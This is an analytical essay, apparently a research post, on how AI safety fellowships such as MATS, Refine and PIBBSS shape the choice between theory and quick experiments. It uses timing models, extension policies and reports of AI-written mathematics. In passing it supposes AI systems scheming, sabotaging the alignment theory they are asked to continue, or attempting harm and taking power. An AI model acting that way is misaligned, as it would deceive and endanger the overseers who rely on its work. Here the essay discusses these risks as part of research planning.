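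John Teichman of MATS updated the findings with 23 interviews in late 2025. Organisations still strongly preferred iterators, but most of the technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine work of running experiments. If they are right, the skills that short projects teach best will soon matter less. The forecast is uncertain, since the people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need. Faster experiments could also strengthen the case for short projects as training, because a fellow could go through more complete cycles in a summer.

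Employers also told Teichman that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish someone who is independent from someone who does well under close supervision. Some suggested four-week work trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. These trials might improve hiring, but they would leave even less time for learning and almost none for theory.

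### Learning the taste of a first project

Teichman's interviewees considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It is the ability to recognise promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. People develop it partly by guessing what will work and finding out whether they were right. The best argument for short projects is that they allow many guesses. A serious objection is that a fellow whose guesses are all about experiments that take a few days learns to recognise good experiments of that kind. She may come to mistake a slow problem for a bad one because it has produced no results after a month.

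One fellow from 2023 said the program had made them more realistic about research agendas, and that the ones they started with were perhaps too grand. This could be the judgement a beginner needs, or it could be what Wentworth describes in Carol, who turns away from a hard problem and then finds reasons to justify doing so.

In a 2023 MATS post responding to critics of rapid growth in the field, Kidd took seriously the related concern that newcomers could lower the quality of the field's thinking by being naive or too deferential. A naive newcomer ignores what experts have already worked out, while a deferential one copies her mentor's views without examining the assumptions behind them. Correcting one problem can easily cause the other, because complete freedom lets a fellow repeat old mistakes, while a finished plan lets her avoid thinking about why anyone would want the answer.

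Experiments give a novice some protection against naivety, because a model may not behave as she expected. They protect her much less against deference to her mentor, since she can run every experiment correctly without ever asking whether the mentor's agenda makes sense. Both dangers are greater in theoretical work, where often only another theorist can tell her that she is wrong, and in a short fellowship that person is usually her mentor.

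MATS's remedies in 2023 included encouraging fellows to own their projects, inviting speakers with opposing views, and housing people from different streams together. It told fellows to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' models, and several changed mentors when their interests diverged. Another remedy was a required research plan, in which fellows had to explain which danger they were addressing and how their work would help. They lost the most marks on those sections. MATS also ran a course meant to give everyone a broad view of the field, but about a quarter of participants attended none of its four discussions, and some mentors had told them to give it low priority.

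If first projects fixed people's tastes, one would expect few alumni to move from quick experiments to long-term research. The available career figures can't show whether that happens. In a 2024 survey answered by 72 alumni (46 per cent), MATS found that 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Either group could include someone who had spent two years on a single theorem and someone who had published six quick experiments. Publication counts, such as MATS's finding that 75 per cent of fellows in its spring 2024 extension had published in some form, don't distinguish between these kinds of work either.

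In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined a larger group, using 647 profiles from nine fellowships. He estimated that about 80 per cent were working in AI safety, but called the figure directional because he had produced it quickly with AI tools and his own judgement. The profiles covered only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and some of them were still fellows. He left open how many would have entered the field anyway.

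A few alumni went on to set a direction for others. By May 2023, three had started Apollo Research, Leap Labs and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So a short fellowship doesn't stop everyone from becoming more than an iterator, though people who found organisations within a year or two may already have been close to that when they applied.

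## Whether quick experiments are the better bet

If short fellowships do push people from theory into experiments, that may help the field. The case for experiments has three premises: real systems expose researchers' mistakes, today's models are similar enough to the dangerous ones people fear, and powerful AI may arrive before slow research pays off. Each premise must hold to some degree, because feedback from systems unlike the dangerous ones is of little use, and a field with plenty of time could do its theory first.

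### Real systems expose mistakes

A researcher can hold on to a bad idea for years if nothing forces her to notice the problem. When Rao and colleagues came to doubt their cure for emergent misalignment, they could correct the data and retrain the model, whereas a theorist who has picked the wrong definition has no experiment to rerun.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team made this case in a reply to *What just happened?* (2026), a critique of the field by Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher. The team studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. According to the reply, people overrate their ability to recognise progress through argument, and practical applications help to tell real insights from illusory ones. The team's head also defended trying simple methods first. For example, if debate between AI systems seemed to work but nobody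 had studied plain training on human ratings, the benefit might be coming from the ratings.

But an experiment exposes only the mistakes that affect its result. A method that works on every model available today may fail on the next one, and researchers can't predict when from past successes alone. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about most AI companies' methods in *Sequent*. They are founding a non-profit, also called Sequent, to pursue theory alongside experiments. They want principled reasons to expect that models that behave well in training and tests, where developers control the conditions, will keep doing so on long tasks in the real world.

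Irving and colleagues see proofs and experiments as two ways to catch false progress. They want both because a theorem about a simplified system may not hold for a real one. On this view, the value of feedback is a good reason for theorists to stay close to experiments, but a weaker reason to have few theorists.

Feedback is also of limited use to someone who doesn't know why she is running the experiment. A commenter on Ngo's critique thought many junior researchers in AI control had partly wasted their time because small grants and training programs had them building things by day three. The commenter suggested six weeks of reading and writing about Redwood Research's reasons for the work, then two weeks of proposing experiments for AI companies to run. This would leave four weeks of a twelve-week fellowship for anything else. The commenter suspected mentors would welcome such a plan more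 than junior researchers expect.

### How similar today's models are

Paul Christiano argued that general AI might come from existing methods, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and that early work on the safety of such systems could be useful. Ngo dislikes much of what followed from this argument, but he thinks events have confirmed the prediction. *My research agenda and work* also starts from language models and tries to predict what they will be like with more human-like abilities added.

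However, even if developers build a dangerous system by familiar methods, it could differ from today's models in one crucial way: it might be capable enough to succeed the first time it tries to do serious harm. A weak model that tries will probably fail, and people can learn from the attempt. Ngo objects that developers have no solid signal of how close their systems are to taking power, so a plan can seem to be working until it fails. *Defining alignment research* treats it as an open question whether techniques for handling the worst behaviour of existing models will help with more capable ones.

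Someone can also accept that the models are similar and still want theory. Ngo, for example, hopes to use agent foundations to align neural networks that companies build in the ordinary way. He thinks Christiano overlooked this option by treating a deeper understanding of intelligence mainly as a route to building a different kind of AI. So the similarity is a reason to study neural networks, but it doesn't settle whether to use experiments or mathematics.

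### How much depends on the date

Suppose a quick project takes one year to become useful, a slow agenda takes ten, and neither helps unless it is ready before powerful AI arrives. Suppose too that if powerful AI hasn't yet arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same. The table shows how the choice depends on the median arrival date, the date by which powerful AI is as likely as not to have arrived.

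| Median arrival | Quick project ready in time | Slow agenda ready in time | How many times more the slow agenda must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 79% | 10% | 8 |
| 10 years | 93% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 20 years | 97% | 71% | 1.4 |

Someone who thinks the slow agenda is worth three times as much should choose the quick project if the median is less than about 5.7 years away, and the slow agenda otherwise. So two people who agree about the quality of every project can still disagree about what fellows should do, because they place the median at different dates.

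Uncertainty about the date favours the slow agenda more than one might expect. If someone gives equal weight to the top and bottom rows, the slow agenda needs to be worth only 2.2 times as much as the quick experiments to be the better bet, because most of its value comes from cases where there is time to finish it. A planner who treats the most likely date as certain will overlook this effect.

Irving and colleagues think superintelligence may come in the next few years, and they discuss how theory could affect the training of the most advanced models within two or three years. That puts them near the top row, yet they are betting on theory, mainly because they hope AI systems will speed it up. Ngo advises people to panic less about short timelines. He recalls a 2019 talk in which Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, argued that general AI was about six years away. Anyone who planned by that date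 would have rejected a seven-year agenda that could have finished in 2026. Ngo still thinks Leike was closer to the truth than most of his colleagues, because progress was faster than almost anyone had expected. The episode is a reason not to plan around a single date, but it gives little reason to assume a late one.

### Leaving unfinished theory to an AI system

The table assigns no value to unfinished work. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that it should, because once AI systems can do research, people could direct them to continue theories that humans have only started. Without those partial theories, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study. The argument applies especially to agent foundations, since research on current language models may be useful sooner anyway.

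A sceptical commenter guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful. But even if an unfinished agenda is worth only a tenth of a finished one, the required factor in the table's top row falls from 8 to about 4. If it is worth half, the factor falls to 1.4.

Someone still has to put the AI systems to work on the theory. Another commenter pointed out that company leaders are unlikely to spend computing power on an agenda they don't respect, so theorists would need to convince them that the work is credible. A third replied that outsiders can use public models on whatever they like. That depends on continued access, and Irving and colleagues expect some of the best models to be unavailable to the public for significant periods. They want Sequent to be large partly so that it can afford the security that companies may demand. A fellow who leaves behind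 twelve weeks of notes on trust between learning processes can't afford that security alone, but an organisation like Sequent might build on her notes.

The notes could also be wrong. If the field's current ideas about agents are misguided, AI systems that start from them may waste a lot of effort.

People would then have to judge what the AI systems produced. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes checking a piece of research from checking the process that produced it. When a colleague hands over a proof, people often have good evidence that she was trying to get it right. They may lack that evidence for an AI system, so more depends on checking the research itself. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that can be checked with experiments or formal methods. He is more worried about conceptual research, which people mostly have to check by thinking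 about whether the arguments are good, and he notes that they already disagree about the quality of existing alignment research.

Handing theory over to AI systems therefore looks most promising when the theory already has precise definitions. Conceptual work is harder to hand over, which is a reason for people to do more of it now. People who have spent years on a problem will also presumably be better judges of an AI system's attempt at it.

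Experimenters have a good answer to this. Carlsmith expects automated experiments to help with other research, for example by testing ways to supervise AI systems and catch them scheming. If an AI system might sabotage the theory it is supposed to continue, somebody has to do that work before the theory can be safely handed over. The timelines argument can therefore justify some theory now, but the eventual value of that theory would depend on successful experiments.

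### Seven hundred manuscripts

AI progress in mathematics has made the handover easier to imagine. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

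Most of the results had no independent confirmation at the time. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried that some of the remaining proofs might contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

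Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version matched the problem, and they accepted it on 10 November. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

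This is about as close as anyone has come to testing the timelines argument. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s but nobody had carried through to the end. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no comparable groundwork, and Witten guesses that a solution is pretty far off.

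So an AI system completed a theory that a person had left unfinished, and people accepted the result without fully following it. But Balaban's techniques were far more developed than anything a fellow could write in twelve weeks, and the physicists had an official statement to compare the Lean code with. Agent foundations mostly has neither techniques that developed nor official statements to check a proof against.

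### A proof still needs a definition

A computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people have to decide whether the definitions capture what they care about. Suppose a definition lets one AI system trust another once the other has given a thousand correct answers. An AI system might prove an impressive theorem about this kind of trust, and the proof checker Lean might confirm every line. The definition would still allow trust in a system that gives a thousand correct answers and then misbehaves.

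People can easily lose track of what a computer has checked, even with a famous problem. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the computer-checked Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mismatch like this would be more worrying if the theorem were about whether an AI system is safe.

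Irving and colleagues suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they think AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. That judgement may be improving. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect some of the questions in OpenAI's manuscripts came from the model itself, because they are so specific or go so much against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. But the definitions needed for a specific question in an established field usually exist already, so posing one is easier than working out what trust should mean.

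In the version of the earlier timing model where a theorist must find a definition before she can prove a theorem, she has almost no chance of finishing by week 12. If AI cut the average time for the proof from fifteen weeks to one, her chance would rise to only 7 per cent, because she would still need to prepare and to find the definition. If AI also halved her preparation time, her chance would be 33 per cent. An AI system that teaches well could therefore matter more in a short fellowship than one that proves theorems.

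Fellows are already using this kind of help. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a MATS project that Ngo mentored, is about games that people play with their own future selves. Its author developed the mathematics with substantial AI assistance. It's hard to know how much time that saved.

AI systems are also making experiments cheaper. Irving and colleagues think coding agents have improved so much since late 2025 that automated experiments are now feasible. If an AI agent could run a fellow's experiment cheaply next year, the case for running it now depends on how urgently anyone needs the answer, or on what the fellow learns by doing it.

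### Where the next fellow should go

People can think experiments are better on average and still want more theory. Suppose 90 researchers run experiments worth 10 points each, and 10 do theory worth 5 points each. If the best experiments are already under way, one more experimenter might add 2 points, while one more theorist might add 4. The next fellow should then do theory, even though the average experimenter contributes twice as much as the average theorist.

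The same reasoning supports a portfolio of bets that needn't all succeed. If ten independent agendas each had a 5 per cent chance of working, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one did. They are unlikely to be fully independent, since several might fail together if, for instance, AI systems turn out to be poor at continuing them. Irving and colleagues are building Sequent as a portfolio, and think that safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few bets, most of them purely empirical. They have an interest in this diagnosis because they are trying to raise $100 million to $150 million for their alternative, but it fits the small share of theory at MATS. Ryan Kidd gave a similar reason in 2023 for including some speculative streams there.

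How neglected theory is depends on what one counts. *PSA*, a post from June 2026, claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. Its short list of those who do includes the Alignment Research Center, probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. It excludes most evaluations, control and policy work. One critic replied that this was a significant overstatement, because making current models more honest also teaches people about overseeing later ones. But the critic agreed that machine learning researchers, policymakers and effective altruists underrate foundational work.

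However, nobody has measured how much one more theorist adds, and the answer may depend heavily on where she works. Irving and colleagues believe science moves fastest when talented people work in the same building and talk regularly. If they are right, one theorist in a program with no others may achieve very little, while ten together could achieve more than ten times as much. A program that sends its next fellow into theory without a good mentor is probably putting her in the wrong place, even if the field needs more theorists.

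### The dispute over pragmatic alignment

Ngo distrusts marginal arguments of this kind. He uses "pragmatic alignment" to describe a culture in which people justify research by its expected effect on how AI turns out, but almost never challenge others who misuse such justifications. The future could go so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which her preferred work helps.

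Ngo's main evidence is the history of AI companies. In 2021, for example, when he was at OpenAI, researchers there worked on WebGPT, a system that could browse the web, partly because they thought looking things up would make models more honest. He describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development. He makes similar complaints about training on human ratings at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, though he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

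As a remedy, Ngo suggests choosing research as though choosing for many people at once, and preferring work that rewards deep investigation. He thinks agent foundations is making very important progress, but he also praises experiments that try to explain something surprising, including early work on the circuits inside neural networks. He distinguishes trying to understand a system from trying to make it work, so a fellowship could satisfy him with a summer of experiments aimed at understanding.

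His warning also applies to the marginal case for theory. If ten programs each notice that theory is neglected and move 20 fellows into it, 200 people may end up competing for a handful of mentors. Programs that considered what they should all do together would be less likely to make that mistake.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team wanted a fuller account of the benefits before accepting that practical alignment research had made things worse. Current models could have been more destructive and could have lacked the readable reasoning that people now monitor. Making a model safer also tends to make it a better product, so commercial gains alone don't show that the research was a mistake. Ngo replied that much of the good news was luck and nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. This uncertainty makes his charge of self-deception hard to refute, but it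 also means he can't show that the field would have done better with less of this research.

*Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply from September 2026, objects that better intellectual norms will achieve little if nobody with power pays attention. It proposes a separate intellectual branch of the field, with other people working on politics and money. Theory could have a place in this arrangement, but it would still need funding.

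The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague took a course close to the one Ngo recommends. According to one of its researchers, members discussed several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023, chose not to write them up, and kept working on a theory of agents made up of other agents. He said they got almost no credit for the ideas they held back, and had trouble keeping people and raising money. The group's funding has grown since 2026, but three years is a long wait for someone on a twelve-week fellowship.

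## What extension phases change

Most MATS fellows who apply for an extension phase get one, so the first twelve weeks are often only part of the fellowship. A fellow who expects nine months instead of three has much less reason to avoid theory, so extensions could remove a good part of the pressure towards quick experiments. But fellows choose their projects in the first weeks, before they know whether they will get the extra time.

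### Four more months in 2024

MATS has described one extension in detail, which ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024 after a ten-week main phase. Fifty fellows applied and MATS accepted 36. Applicants needed an endorsement from their mentor, outside funding and a good research plan.

Almost all the fellows wanted the extension so they could continue their research. They told MATS they had only started to build momentum in the ten weeks and were far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could easily judge.

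Few of these people were held up by theoretical work. In the cohort's final talks, 37 per cent were on mechanistic interpretability, which is largely experimental. So the main phase is often too short even for experiments. Mentors also found it too short. Many had hoped the program would advance their own research agendas, but far fewer said afterwards that it had. MATS thinks this was mainly because first-time mentors expected more than could be done in ten weeks.

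In the timing example, an experimenter has an 80 per cent chance of a result by week 10, which looks too high if the result has to be a paper. If an experiment took 15 weeks on average after preparation instead of 5, the factor at week 12 would fall from 13 to about 7.5. But a publishable theorem presumably takes longer than a presentable one too, so the true factor could be above or below 7.5.

About 75 per cent of the extension fellows published their research as a paper, blog post or codebase. MATS also gives a figure of 57 per cent for peer-reviewed work, which its summary applies to those who published and its main text applies to the whole cohort. For a cohort of 36, the first reading gives about 15 people with a peer-reviewed paper and the second about 21.

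Either number is respectable for people who had been far from publishing in March. But MATS doesn't compare the fellows with the 14 applicants it had not accepted, some of whom may have finished their papers anyway. A third of the fellows felt they had fallen short of their goals, a third felt they had met them, and a third felt they had exceeded them.

The career results come from a follow-up with 18 respondents, and an earlier survey of career plans had 16. At the follow-up, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety, another 22 per cent were doing some safety-related work, and 17 per cent (three people) had no job. A third were doing independent research and 22 per cent were pursuing a PhD.

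Some of MATS's figures are inconsistent. In one place it reports that 6 per cent of respondents were at technical safety organisations, and in another that about 17 per cent had found work at established organisations. With 18 respondents, that is a difference of two people, and the second category may be broader. MATS also says in most places that the follow-up took place five months after the program, but in one place it says three. Five months is closer, since the data are from early December.

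### What the extra months were for

Fellows described exploring ideas in the main phase and carrying them out in the extension. During the extension, they had fewer events and more freedom, and they finished experiments and turned them into papers. One fellow, Sara Price, valued the extra time to explore independently and work with people from other streams. Most fellows, though, spent the extra months on the project they already had.

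Fellows also had good reasons to want a paper. At the end of the main phase, more fellows named publication record as a career obstacle than named any other. Almost all respondents to the career survey hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a leading AI company and did so, although one person got a technical job outside safety at such a company.

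Conference deadlines shortened the extension for many fellows. Submissions to NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, closed on 22 May, about seven weeks into the extension. A fellow who wanted to submit a paper there therefore had 19 weeks from the start of the research phase, rather than the roughly 26 weeks in the two phases combined. In the timing example, a theory result must be worth about 3.7 experimental ones at week 19, compared with 2.4 at week 26. MATS was considering soft milestones tied to conference deadlines, which would probably help fellows finish but would make those dates matter even more.

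A week in the extension may also help a novice theorist less than a week in the main phase. Mentors met fellows less often, and former fellows advised their successors to plan for a mentor's absence. According to MATS's later account, about 45 per cent worked remotely, and some fellows felt isolated. An experimenter with a working codebase can manage fairly well for a month under these conditions, but a theorist may not discover a mistake in a definition until someone else reads it.

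### The terms in 2026

Extensions now last 6 or 12 months. MATS runs them mainly from London, but fellows can also work in Berkeley or Washington, D.C., or remotely if their mentor agrees. Fellows no longer have to find their own funding, because MATS arranges it for a stipend, housing and computing. MATS says the stipend for the winter 2027 cohort is $7,680 a month, 20 per cent more than in the main phase.

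MATS accepts about 80 per cent of fellows who apply for an extension. An advertisement for the autumn 2026 cohort gave over 80 per cent as the share of all fellows who receive one, but it may have left out the words "who apply". In January, MATS (2026) put the share of fellows who continue at about 75 per cent. If that figure and the 80 per cent acceptance rate are both right, about 94 per cent of fellows apply.

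The same announcement estimated that fellows spend about 60 per cent of their time at MATS in the extension. The share would be roughly that if three quarters of them stayed for six months after a twelve-week main phase. For most fellows, then, MATS lasts about nine months, with a review after three.

MATS's new Residency goes further and includes a two-year post as a staff researcher. MATS wants residents to take calculated risks without fear of unconventional outcomes. However, it takes at most 30 people a year, all of whom must already have a substantial body of work, published or not, so newcomers can't start a slow project there, though they might hope to continue one there later.

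Fellows in the longer single-phase programs at Anthropic, Constellation and OpenAI get less time than someone who completes a MATS extension, but they know from the first day how much time they have.

### What a fellow can count on

The timing example shows how much that certainty matters. If an extension adds 24 weeks, a fellow who gets one has until week 36. For each of four rules about who gets the extra time, the table shows how many experimental results a theory result must be worth for theory to be the better choice.

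| Who gets the extra 24 weeks | If one result is enough | If every result counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 | 30 |
| Everyone | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| 80 per cent, regardless of early results | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Only fellows with a result by week 12 | 13 | 52 |

When 80 per cent of fellows get an extension regardless of their results, an experimenter has a 97 per cent chance of eventually producing something, compared with 48 per cent for a theorist. Theorists do almost as well under this rule as they would if everyone were extended. A fellow who thinks a theory result is worth three experimental results should choose theory under either rule.

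If MATS extended only fellows with a result by week 12, the factor would stay at 13, the same as with no extension. The 94 per cent of theorists without a result by then would have to leave, even though they needed the extra time.

In the last column, where extensions depend on results, the factor rises from 30 to 52. An experimenter who gets the extra 24 weeks can expect almost five more results from them, but a theorist seldom gets the extension. A results-based extension can therefore favour experiments even more than having no extension, and a program that triples its length this way could end up with less theory.

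We can't infer which rule a program follows from its overall acceptance rate. Suppose 80 out of 100 applicants have an early result. A program that accepts only those 80 has an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, and so does a program that accepts 80 per cent of applicants with an early result and 80 per cent of those without. When one result is enough, the factor is 13 in the first program and 2 in the second.

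In week one, a fellow's choice between theory and experiments depends on her chance of getting an extension if she has nothing to show by week 12. If she values one theory result as much as five experiments, theory is the better choice when that chance is above about 22 per cent. At 44 per cent, theory would be as attractive as in a program that guarantees 21 weeks, about the length of OpenAI's.

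A fellow chooses based on her own estimate of her chances of an extension, so if she wrongly believes that only people with results get one, she will choose as though that were true. For the cohort that began in January 2024, the call for applications described the four-month extension and stated that acceptance depended largely on a mentor's endorsement and external funding. A cautious reader could easily have concluded that a funder would want to see results.

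### How MATS judges applications

MATS has not usually required results. In summer 2023 it told fellows that their research plans would affect decisions about the extension but their final talks would not. Fellows could present incomplete work, but MATS warned them in *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023) that funders might attend and that a talk could help or hurt a grant application. Half the marks for the talk were for describing the project and its findings, so a theorist with no findings had some reason to worry.

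Ten MATS alumni graded the midpoint research plans for the 2024 extension. They could give up to 20 points for the danger the research addressed, 40 for how the work would help, and 40 for planned activities and outputs. No points were specifically for results. The early date also helped theorists, because many experimenters would have had little to show by week 5 either.

The plan may still have favoured experiments, because MATS wanted it to follow the SMART principles, which usually means goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. An experimenter can promise to train six models by June, whereas someone looking for the right definition of trust can say what she will try but can't honestly say when she will find it.

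Outside funding was probably the hardest requirement to meet. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that paid for much of this research, received 42 applications from the cohort for the extension and approved 30. Five more fellows already had grants they could use. That makes 35 funded fellows, nearly as many as the 36 MATS accepted, though some of the 36 may have had other funders. According to MATS, candidates had to write a grant application midway through the program, so funders also based their decisions largely on plans.

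The accepted fellows' accounts are the best evidence that MATS and the funders did not require finished work. If almost all of them were far from publishable results when the main phase ended, such a requirement would have excluded most of them. But they may have had promising early data, which a theorist might not have had.

MATS has since changed what it reviews. According to MATS (2025), the main criteria for the summer 2025 cohort were the mentor's endorsement and the research plan, which reviewers read without knowing whose it was. By January 2026, the anonymous review covered all the milestones of the main phase, including the final poster. Results can therefore count for more than in 2023, when MATS excluded the final talk from the decision.

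How much this hurts theorists depends on what reviewers expect from a poster. MATS asks fellows in its Theory track for something concrete by the end of the program, but a conceptual write-up or technical report is enough. The autumn 2026 rules refer to fellows who "demonstrate strong research potential", which theorists could do just as well with a good definition as with a good experiment. But reviewers who take that phrase to mean an experiment would reach a different decision.

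MATS's unsigned analysis *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared grades on research plans with later outcomes in three recent cohorts. The grades barely correlated with whether fellows later published (between −0.03 and +0.08, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Their correlation with mentors' ratings was also weak, and fell from 0.23 to 0.06 over the three cohorts. If reviewers rely on these grades, they are at least not favouring people who will publish quickly. The weak correlation with mentors' ratings also suggests that a mentor's endorsement and the research plan are separate tests, and a theorist might do well on one and badly on the other.

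For a theorist, the mentor's endorsement probably matters more than any rubric. A mentor who works on agent foundations knows that a fellow may have spent ten weeks well without proving anything, while one who runs fast experiments may see the same ten weeks as a failure. Under current rules, a fellow's prospects may therefore depend on the stream she joined, which also largely determined her project.

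This may explain why generous extensions have not made theory common. Fellows who joined MATS in summer 2025 could apply for 6 to 12 more months, but only five of their 71 projects were theory. With a factor of 2, one might have expected more. Fellows may have doubted that they would get the time, or that theory was worth even two experiments. But most of them had mentors who weren't offering theory projects.

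MATS could address the first of these reasons fairly easily by publishing the acceptance rate for applicants who had no results at the end of the main phase. It could also promise some theory fellows the extension before they choose a project, on condition that they are still working seriously at the midpoint. If it already accepts most of them, the promise would add few extensions. MATS would have to make the promise before week two, because waiting until fellows apply for the extension would be too late to affect their choice of project.

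## Programs built for theory and conceptual work

Some organisers have designed short programs for theory or conceptual work, instead of adding months to a general fellowship. Four such programs differ a lot in whom they admit, what final work they require and how they deal with the shortage of theory mentors.

Refine ran once, from August to October 2022, at the AI safety company Conjecture. It was an incubator for people who might invent new approaches to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. PIBBSS has paired researchers from other disciplines with AI safety mentors since 2022. The organisation that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship has kept its old name. The Theory track at MATS has the program's standard main phase, which lasts ten weeks in autumn 2026. At AFFINE, a seminar in the Czech countryside in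 spring 2026, participants studied the most fundamental difficulties of alignment and did not have to hand in any work.

| Program | Length | People admitted | Output | Mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | 3 months | 5 people with unorthodox ways of thinking | a radically new research agenda | one generalist for everyone |
| PIBBSS | about 3 months | mostly PhD students and postdocs from other fields | a project, presented at a symposium | usually one mentor per fellow |
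| MATS Theory track | 10 weeks | people who have shown they can do hard formal work | a paper, report, write-up or formal result | a mentor with an existing agenda |
| AFFINE | 1 month | 30 people, with varying knowledge of alignment | none | participants teach one another, with mentors on hand |

### Zero out of five

Adam Shimi, who founded and ran Refine, thought that mentors in the field mostly steered newcomers towards a few existing research directions. He wanted more people who, like John Wentworth, had their own agendas. So he gave every participant feedback himself instead of assigning them to specialists. Participants spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment researchers can know anything about systems that don't exist yet. For the next ten weeks they came up with ideas, got feedback and wrote.

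Shimi also worried that constant assessment would wear people down. He decided to judge participants when he selected them and again after the program, but not in between.

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* judges that the program succeeded with none of its five participants. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training first.

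Refine did fairly well by most other standards. The five participants published about 25 posts. All of them said they would highly recommend the program and that it was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though others were negative. Two of the five, however, were already deeply involved in the field when they arrived.

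Shimi blamed recruitment, selection and the program's structure. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, which would not reach linguists or sociologists. He thought each participant still needed to improve at something, such as generating ideas or coping with the hardships of independent research. He had spent most of the sessions on a couple of general concepts and on feedback, and wished he had started with an overview of the field and exercises in finding flaws in people's models of alignment.

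Joe Collman, who also criticised MATS's aims, thought the target was too harsh. He argued that even a program that did everything right would find very few new directions, and that its most common success would be a variation on a current approach. He agreed that Refine's three months were clearly too short, but warned that whoever runs a longer program must meet a high standard, because participants might have done better research elsewhere.

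One cohort of five is too small to settle this. If each participant had a 10 per cent chance of starting a radically new agenda, 59 per cent of cohorts this size would still produce none. At 20 per cent, about a third would produce none, and at 45 per cent, about one in twenty would. A result of none out of five is therefore consistent with Collman's view that success is very rare, but also with a program that usually produces at least one new agenda and was unlucky.

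The score doesn't show the cause either, because all five participants had the same recruiter, structure and three months. If Shimi had run a second cohort for a year, and the extra time had tripled each person's chance of success from 5 to 15 per cent, that cohort would still have had a 44 per cent chance of scoring zero.

Shimi also did the count only a few weeks after the program ended, which is early to judge a research agenda. Linda Linsefors, one of the five, was a mentor at AFFINE less than four years later. That doesn't make her a success by Shimi's standard, but it suggests that nobody could tell much about the participants in November 2022.

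Shimi never got to improve his score because he came to doubt the goal it measured. Training other people to find the right approach leaves the hard question to them, and he had a plan for tackling it himself. He expected MATS and PIBBSS to do much of what Refine had been for. He thought MATS would miss people with very different backgrounds, but PIBBSS was trying to reach them.

### When theory needs less preparation

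In its first year, PIBBSS had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. The fellows came from fields such as philosophy, physics, neuroscience and evolutionary biology, and spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the twelve-week fellowship began. PIBBSS judged that six to ten of them made interesting progress, but that by the end they had written up too little of it for others to read. It suspected this was partly because academics tend to aim for papers when a forum post would be quicker.

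Nine of the fellows' projects were about agent foundations, complex systems or digital minds. These made the most consistent progress, which critics of short fellowships might not expect. Another five tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to present-day machine learning, and had the most trouble. The ones that succeeded were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning. Only two fellows did experimental or applied projects.

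In the timing model, a theorist needs ten weeks of preparation and an experimenter needs two. For many PIBBSS fellows, the preparation times may have been closer to the reverse. A philosopher who works on decision theory already knows much of the vocabulary of agent foundations but would need weeks to learn how to train a model, so a short deadline might push her towards theory. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from 14 projects and the organisers' own judgement of them.

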